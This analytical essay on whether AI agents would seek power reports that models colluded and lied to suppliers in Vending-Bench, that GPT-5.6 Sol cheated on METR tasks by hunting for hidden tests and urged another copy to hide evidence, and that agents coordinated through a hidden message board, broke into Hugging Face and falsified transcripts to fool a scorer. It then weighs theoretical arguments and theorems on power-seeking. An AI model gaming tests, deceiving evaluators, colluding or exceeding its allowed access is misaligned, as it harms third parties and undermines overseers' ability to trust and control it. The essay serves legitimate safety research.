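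The models also gave different reasons for not colluding. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused because integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 called collusion risky and "probably against the rules", and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* concludes that the model was more concerned about the consequences than opposed to collusion itself. Such a model might collude if it expected no penalty.

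It is unclear whether cheating increases earnings, even here. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less, and Sol finished first in the July round after breaking the agreement it had proposed. Sol ended with about $7,400 and Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that was its average in the test without competitors. But GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The outlet's source is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an interest in the result.

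Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, in what it called a "dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs classes this as power-seeking. The plan involved control over another business, but the game allows such trades, and the purpose was to dictate the rival's prices. The test ended after a simulated year, so it can't show whether Fable 5 would have kept that control once it was no longer profitable.

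### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, expresses an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the agent succeeds half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same attempts at software tasks.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
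|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because they depend heavily on the longest tasks. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data on several of those tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

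METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. Sol's cheating included looking for information about hidden tests and for the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. Earlier models had also cheated, in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026).

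People also cheat by looking for the answer sheet, and it gains nothing beyond the score. METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating, it would probably also catch systematic power-seeking. That inference holds only if power-seeking is as visible as cheating. METR itself mentions that Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

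### The attack on Hugging Face

Less than two weeks after METR's post, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events for METR from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

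Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. The instructions told the agents to use only that flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.

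OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding records that showed how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

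No program ranked the agents' plans, but their numbers did some of the work of a search. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would find a way into Hugging Face by itself. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 = 86%

One agent found working credentials on 10 July and a way into the servers the next morning, and shared both. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. In best-of-n, by contrast, a discovery in one draft has no effect on the other drafts. The agents' failed attempts also had real effects, unlike the moves AlphaGo considered and rejected, which were never played.

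Hardly anyone taking a test would break into another company to find out how the examiner gives marks, and taken as a whole, this plan is further from ordinary human behaviour than any of the other cases. But it was the normal choice among the agents on the board. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers. A LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* notes that Wijk and colleagues also quote one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious.

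The original prompt ruled out other methods, so it can't have asked for any of this behaviour. The agents had a reason to look for other methods because they faced impossible tasks, and they had time to look because their budgets lasted for days. Once on the message board, they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Training probably contributed too. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The investigators report that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. One OpenAI researcher said that training had taught them to cooperate in certain cases. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so it is still unknown how much each cause contributed.

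The agents' plan was power-seeking in the full sense, since they obtained administrator rights on an OpenAI system and moved through Hugging Face's servers, far beyond what anyone had meant to allow. They seem to have sought this access as a way to get a passing score. One of the main organising agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. It apparently gave up because no connection was found, though it may simply have run out of budget. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, some of those still running noted that they had lost access and either waited or told the others.

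Some agents put the group ahead of their own scores, running experiments that were likely to ruin their own task in order to get information for the group. A group whose members make such sacrifices could pursue larger aims than a single agent could, but these agents were still trying to pass the test.

This evidence about motives has limits. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also did not examine the days after 13 July, when, according to OpenAI, agents compromised more of its systems. They had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say any removal important to their conclusions is marked in the report.

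In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that may be the last. A reader suggests the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for doing so. The transcripts fit that explanation fairly well, but the intrusion was as serious for Hugging Face as it would have been if the system had wanted power for its own sake.

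## Whether the best-scoring plans would be power grabs

The fourth step in the inference from Go is that some rare plans to seize power score highest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and control over other people's computers might be worth far more for a more ambitious goal. Nobody can test the claim by telling an agent to cure cancer by any means and watching what happens, so the case for it rests on arguments about what successful plans have in common.

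### A random plan that works

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raymond Arnold recounts a conversation with John Wentworth, who asks him to imagine someone asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. The oracle isn't trying to gain power, but Wentworth thinks its plan would probably be dangerous anyway, because most plans don't work, most that do involve gathering resources first, and most ways of gathering resources are bad for people.

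Arnold suggests that a careful researcher could read the plans and reject the harmful ones. But the researcher might not recognise the harmful plans, and would have to read very many plans before finding a good one. Wentworth thinks people wrongly imagine an oracle that writes 100 plans, about half of which are reasonable.

Alexander Turner, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, traces a more detailed version of the argument to Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2023 Bensinger imagined taking all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as running a fast emulation of a human brain on a computer, and drawing one at random, with shorter plans more likely. He thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, and that the danger is "in the task itself".

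The preference for short plans matters because, as Wentworth says, human values take a lot of information to describe. Suppose each extra bit in a plan's description halves the plan's probability. If it takes 20 bits to list what the plan mustn't do to people, the plan without the list is 2^20 (about a million) times as likely as the plan with it. A full description of human values would probably take far more than 20 bits.

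People who write plans leave out that list too. A plan to open a bakery doesn't include a rule against murdering the baker next door, because neither the writer nor the reader would consider it. So the argument depends on whether a language model's plans are more like random plans or plans written by people.

### Whether a language model's plans are random

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, objected that human plans don't look like random plans, and took this as evidence that plans from other learning systems needn't either. He added that training on human data gives a network at least some human-like habits of thought. He thought Bensinger had assumed a very pessimistic distribution of plans without arguing for it.

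Bensinger's defenders replied that "random" was never meant to rule out a preference for simple solutions, and that any large difference from human thinking might be enough to cause trouble. Bensinger had argued that a system can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds. One reader answered that developers could ask such a system how a person would do the task and follow that plan. To show that this is dangerous, Bensinger would need an argument about the plans the system predicts people would make, which are a very different set from all the plans that would work.

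Pope has the better argument about a model that writes one plan in the style of its training text. But building a brain emulation may be so far beyond human ability that hardly any human-like plan for it would work. An agent that kept sampling plans until one worked could then end up with a plan very different from ordinary behaviour.

### Which goals are hard enough

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, responded to Arnold's post by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument clearly failed for chess and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to grant it for the galaxy. The argument is worded the same way for each task, so something else has to explain why it would hold for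 curing cancer, as it might for taking over the galaxy, but not for chess.

People need a lot of independent planning to do medical research, but Ngo points out that this may have more to do with how human minds work than with what curing cancer requires. Evolution didn't shape us for chess, and fairly simple programs beat us at it. Perhaps a system could also beat us at medical research without being much good at taking over the world.

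One commenter suggested that a task is dangerous if it is difficult and closely tied to the real world. Ngo agreed but asked why the threshold should be that level of difficulty, rather than half or ten times as much. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold but gave building a product in a crowded industry as an example above it. A narrow program might earn a billion dollars by trading shares, but building such a product requires outwitting competitors. The commenter argued that a system that can do that isn't far from realising it could outwit people in general.

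A third commenter thought even chess would be unsafe with a powerful enough optimiser, because it might drug the grandmaster. A fourth imagined an oracle that advises asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he realises somebody knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Ngo replied that everyone agrees about arbitrarily powerful optimisers, and that he was asking about the first systems able to do something very useful. He accepted that his reasoning would stop helping once systems were general enough to take over easily, even if taking over wasn't their strength.

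Ngo's guess about theorems has held up so far, since language models have solved open problems in mathematics by ordinary mathematical work. But a task that sounds easy becomes hard when the opponent is too strong, as happened with the models that tampered with their chess games. The answer depends on how often ordinary methods work compared with illegitimate ones, and this comparison can be quantified.

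### One power grab in a million plans

Suppose a language model writes human-like plans for some goal. One in a million is a power grab, and power grabs succeed half the time. If the other plans succeed with probability s, the share of power grabs among all successful plans is

(0.000001 × 0.5) / (0.000001 × 0.5 + 0.999999 × s)

| Success rate of other plans | Power grabs among successful plans |
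|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 2 million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 98% |

The model and its power grabs are the same in every row, and only the difficulty of doing the task by ordinary means changes. The tasks on Ngo's list also differ in this difficulty. Beating a grandmaster at chess would go above the top row, because a strong chess program can do it by playing chess. Taking over the galaxy would presumably go below the bottom row. Curing cancer is hard to place, but doctors already cure some cancers with treatments that came from ordinary research.

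In the last row, successes of any kind are so rare that the agent would have to draw about two million plans to find one. If it compared only 100, at most one decision in 10,000 would be a power grab, because of the limit on best-of-n. The 98 percent figure therefore applies to an agent that can draw millions of plans and tell which of them would work.

### Sampling a success or taking the favourite

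Turner argues that Bensinger's claim is about most plans rather than most goals. Turner calls it *success-conditioned convergence*, the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous, and distinguishes it from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that most goals give an AI reason to take similar steps, such as gaining power.

He thinks both claims depend on what he calls the AI's psychology, meaning anything that affects how it chooses its next action. Drawing plans by length and discarding the failures is one way of choosing. According to Turner, people who locate the danger in the task are tacitly assuming another, in which the AI takes

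the plan p with the highest SuccessProbability(p)

These two rules can give opposite results. Sampling among successes depends on the average success rate of ordinary plans, while taking the favourite depends on the best plan the agent has drawn. An average of 1 in 1,000 could mean that every ordinary plan has that chance, or that one plan in 900 has a 90 percent chance and the rest have none. The table shows how often the agent chooses a power grab under each rule, assuming it knows every plan's chance of success.

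| Ordinary plans | Sampling among successes | Best of 1 million | Best of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance | 0.05% | 63% | Almost always |
| 1 in 900 has a 90% chance | 0.05% | Almost never | Almost never |
| Each has a 1 in 100 million chance | 98% | 63% | Almost always |
| 1 in 90 million has a 90% chance | 98% | 63% | Almost never |

In the first row, a power grab with a 50 percent chance of success beats every ordinary plan, so the agent chooses a power grab whenever its drafts include one. In the second row, a million drafts include more than a thousand ordinary plans that are better than any power grab. In the last row, more search makes the agent safer, because a million drafts will probably include a power grab but no good ordinary plan, whereas a billion will include about eleven good ordinary plans.

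Wentworth and Bensinger argue that power helps with almost any hard goal. Even if they are right, an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose a power grab only if no ordinary plan scores higher. A power grab also provokes opposition that an ordinary plan avoids, because it alarms governments, banks and anyone who could shut the agent down. But an ordinary plan might work even better with a little extra power, such as control over its own budget or over the people who could cancel it. The table treats power grabs as a separate kind of plan, so it omits this possibility.

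### A scorer that penalises harm

Turner uses the term *alignment tax* for the chance of success that an AI gives up by choosing only among safe plans. In the first row of the table, the tax is almost 50 percentage points, because the best safe plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. In the second row, there is no tax. Turner says the size of the tax is a fact about the world, separate from whether an AI will accept that loss, which depends on the AI.

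Suppose a developer adds a check that rejects 99 percent of power grabs and no ordinary plans. If the agent samples from the successful plans that pass the check, the chance of picking a power grab falls from the 98 percent in the third row to 33 percent. A check that rejects 99.9 percent of power grabs would lower it to about 5 percent.

If an agent picks the highest-scoring plan, the developer could subtract a full point from the score of every power grab that the check recognises. The agent would then never pick one of those, since even a hopeless ordinary plan would score higher. In the first row, this lowers the chance that the best of a million plans is a power grab from 63 percent to 1 percent. But a billion plans would include about 1,000 power grabs. The check would miss about ten of them, and one of those ten would nearly always score highest.

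In the second and fourth rows, the best of a billion plans is an ordinary one even without the check. So an imperfect check protects people mainly when the agent compares few plans or when good ordinary plans exist. Better ordinary methods for a task also improve safety, even without a check.

### Closing a door between two gas containers

Turner shows that an AI could in principle choose safe plans even if most successful ones are dangerous. A commenter on his post doubts that this settles much, and gives the example of two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. A person who tries to trap more than 55 percent of the particles on the left by closing the door will fail, because almost all arrangements of the particles are close to even. A device could in principle succeed by tracking the particles and moving the door very fast to let them through in only one direction. But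 the number of even arrangements is still a good first explanation of why an ordinary person will fail. The commenter thinks the number of dangerous plans might explain an AI disaster in the same way, but also might not.

The analogy fits a randomly chosen program better than it fits a language model. Training on human text works a little like the device at the door, since it makes some kinds of plan vastly more likely than others. Later training that rewards only success could partly reverse this effect. Turner allows a weaker conjecture, that optimising hard for success will by default produce AIs that choose dangerous plans, largely because dangerous plans are so numerous. Experiments can provide evidence about this conjecture because it concerns the effects of training. It gets modest support from the finding that further reinforcement learning on reasoning made models exploit their scores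 more often.

### Theorems about power

Instrumental convergence also has a mathematical version. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises theorems that Turner and several co-authors published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one. Rewards count less the later they come, by a factor of γ per step. The power of a state s is

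Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s, which is excluded because power concerns the future. E is an average over the rewards the states might have. The fraction in front converts the total into roughly an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so the agent's power there is 0.5, the average reward. An agent that can move freely among k states, or stay where it is, goes to the best one and remains there. Its power is the average value of the highest of k random numbers, which is k/(k + 1), or 0.75 with three states.

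The theorems apply to any set of rewards, not only random ones. They concern all the versions made by swapping those rewards between states. If one region offers all the options of another and more, at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the other. Shutdown offers a single option, so in this sense "most" rewards favour staying on.

In later work Turner extended the result to *satisficers*, agents that pick at random among all outcomes above some threshold. The extension suggests that a modest goal is not necessarily a safe one. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome by shutting down and two by staying on. The three outcomes are worth 10, 3 and 1 in some order, and the agent accepts anything above 5. Shutdown is worth 10 in only two of the six possible orders, so the agent stays on in the other four. If it accepts anything above 2, it still stays on two-thirds of the time,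 averaged over the six orders.

So a modest threshold doesn't change the count. Turner concluded that the important factor is whether the agent's choice follows whatever goal somebody gives it. An imitator's choice doesn't, because it leans toward the behaviour in its training data and has no goal that somebody could replace. The theorems therefore have little bearing on the human-like plans in a base distribution, and are more relevant to an agent that scores those plans and selects among them.

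### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad separates claims that writers often conflate: that power might help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent might pursue power for that reason, and that it might pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A theorem that power is useful therefore doesn't establish that an agent would seize it, let alone on a catastrophic scale.

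In the theorems, an agent has power when it is in a good position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Someone who wants to save the whales has reason to seek power in this sense. Turner and his co-authors only conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and Thorstad says they gave little argument for it.

In one of his objections, a designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. With 99 states, Dreamland has a power of 0.99 by the formula above, compared with 0.75 for three useful states outside. If the theorems predict behaviour, most agents should go to Dreamland and stay there, which would make the danger easy to remove. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as little different from shutdown, in which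 case counting states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

He makes a similar point about swapping rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are also options, helping her has the highest value in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign the values. But adding more crimes to the options doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign the values at random.

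These objections show that the theorems don't predict how a trained model will behave. The theorems still support the narrower warning that designers can't assume an agent will accept being shut down if they don't know which goal their training has produced.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the critique, adds that the AI in the models is clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. It also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who assumes very little about an agent's designers and finds that agents tend to keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less to chance. These tendencies don't amount to seeking power over people.

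Thorstad is less convincing about real models. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. That shows it could recognise an atrocity described to it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. In a 2024 paper, Thorstad does distinguish between understanding morality and being moved by it, and he holds that anyone who expects AI to lack moral motivation has to argue for it. Some of Bensinger's defenders instead put the burden of proof on anyone who expects training on human data to make AI safe.

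### Systems that only imitate

Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues for safety, but only for systems trained to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who had it would accept human extinction, so an AI that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, so a more advanced one should be even less likely to do this.

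They then answer six opposing arguments, most of which involve some part of the program taking over the rest. One, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that predicting people well requires deciding what to think about, so some part of the program has the goal of predicting accurately. That part will try to gain control of the world, because control makes most goals easier to achieve.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a calculation that ends when the prediction is ready. It could explain all its past experience by assuming that its choices affect nothing else. To find a route to power, it would need a more complicated model, in which its choices also affect the outside world through the computer's hardware. Nothing in its experience supports that model, so it has no reason to look for such effects.

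Paul Christiano offers another argument, which he considers possibly correct. A predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data. Those beings could behave like humans for a long time and then insert a well-timed "mistake" that helps them take over. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick our world by chance from all those they might imitate. They argue that a predictor would do better with the simpler hypothesis that its data come directly from such a world.

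Their main argument is strong, but it covers only total control and extinction. People do stage coups, steal from their employers and hide evidence, and a faithful imitator would presumably do these things about as often as the people it learned from. A learned imitation may also give some probability to actions that the person would never take, as the work on pessimistic imitators showed.

The argument also doesn't cover most current agents, because their training goes beyond imitation. It does give reason to think that workable plans for taking over the world are much rarer than the one in a million used in the earlier calculation. If they were one in a trillion, an agent choosing the best of 100 imitated plans would pick one at most once in 10 billion decisions. An imitator with a little selection is therefore still very safe. Heavy selection, or training on the selected plans, would remove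 that safety margin.

### Forecasting rare choices

Developers can't measure a one-in-a-trillion probability by waiting for the event. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare outputs from a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model will respond in some unwanted way, even if it never does so in the test. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add prompts.

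The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

To see how this works, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from four to two. If the pattern continues, it halves again with each tenfold increase:

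| Prompts | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts might never see the behaviour, but could expect some of the prompts in a larger deployment to produce it often.

Jones and colleagues tried this on power-seeking, self-preservation and *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies itself or important information to an outside location. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into, say, a medical or sales assistant with a particular personality. Under each prompt, the same model answered questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of which showed the unwanted trait. A question might ask whether to make a change that would temporarily shut the model down.

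The team used between 100 and 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, 10 to 900 times as many. Across the three traits, the forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. On questions where no prompt in the small test had pushed the probability above 50 percent, the forecasts were off by 14 points and the simpler method by 18. A developer most needs a forecast in these cases, because nothing looked wrong in the small test. When the team averaged over ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

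They also forecast how many system prompts would make the model prefer the unwanted action, using only small tests in which none did. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. A factor of 11 is a large error for many purposes, but forecasts that accurate can still distinguish one prompt in 10,000 from one in 10 million.

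Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations only up to about a thousandfold. They think the line could be extended to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked. A plan that appears once in a trillion drafts is far outside the tested range. They also assume that the test prompts resemble those in use, and they warn that a model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

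### From a rare output to a workable plan

These questions already include the power-seeking option, so the model only has to choose it. An agent making a plan would have to think of the option and work out how to carry it out despite people trying to stop it. So the probability that a model chooses power in a quiz is a poor estimate of the probability that it writes a plan that would gain power.

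The earlier calculation assumed that one plan in a million was a power grab with a 50 percent chance of success. A model might well write a plan to seize power once in a million drafts, because human text contains many stories about seizing power. But suppose only one in a million of those plans had a 50 percent chance of success and the rest would fail. In the hardest case, where ordinary plans succeed once in 100 million, power grabs would then make up 0.005 percent of successful plans instead of 98 percent.

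An agent whose scorer overrates bold plans can still choose a power grab that would fail, and a failed attempt can do a lot of damage. A calculation that counts only successful plans misses these cases.

An agent may fail to carry out a plan that looks good on paper. Suppose the plan takes 50 steps, and at each step the agent has a 90 percent chance of continuing instead of returning to ordinary work. The chance that it completes the plan is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Training that rewards persistence would raise that chance, and human review along the way would lower it.

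An agent may also gain power without writing a plan to do so. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, grew out of a hacking test. If each step looks useful once the last one has succeeded, the agent can be much more likely to take the whole series of steps than its first draft of a plan would suggest. The calculations above count complete plans in advance, so they would underestimate the risk in such cases.
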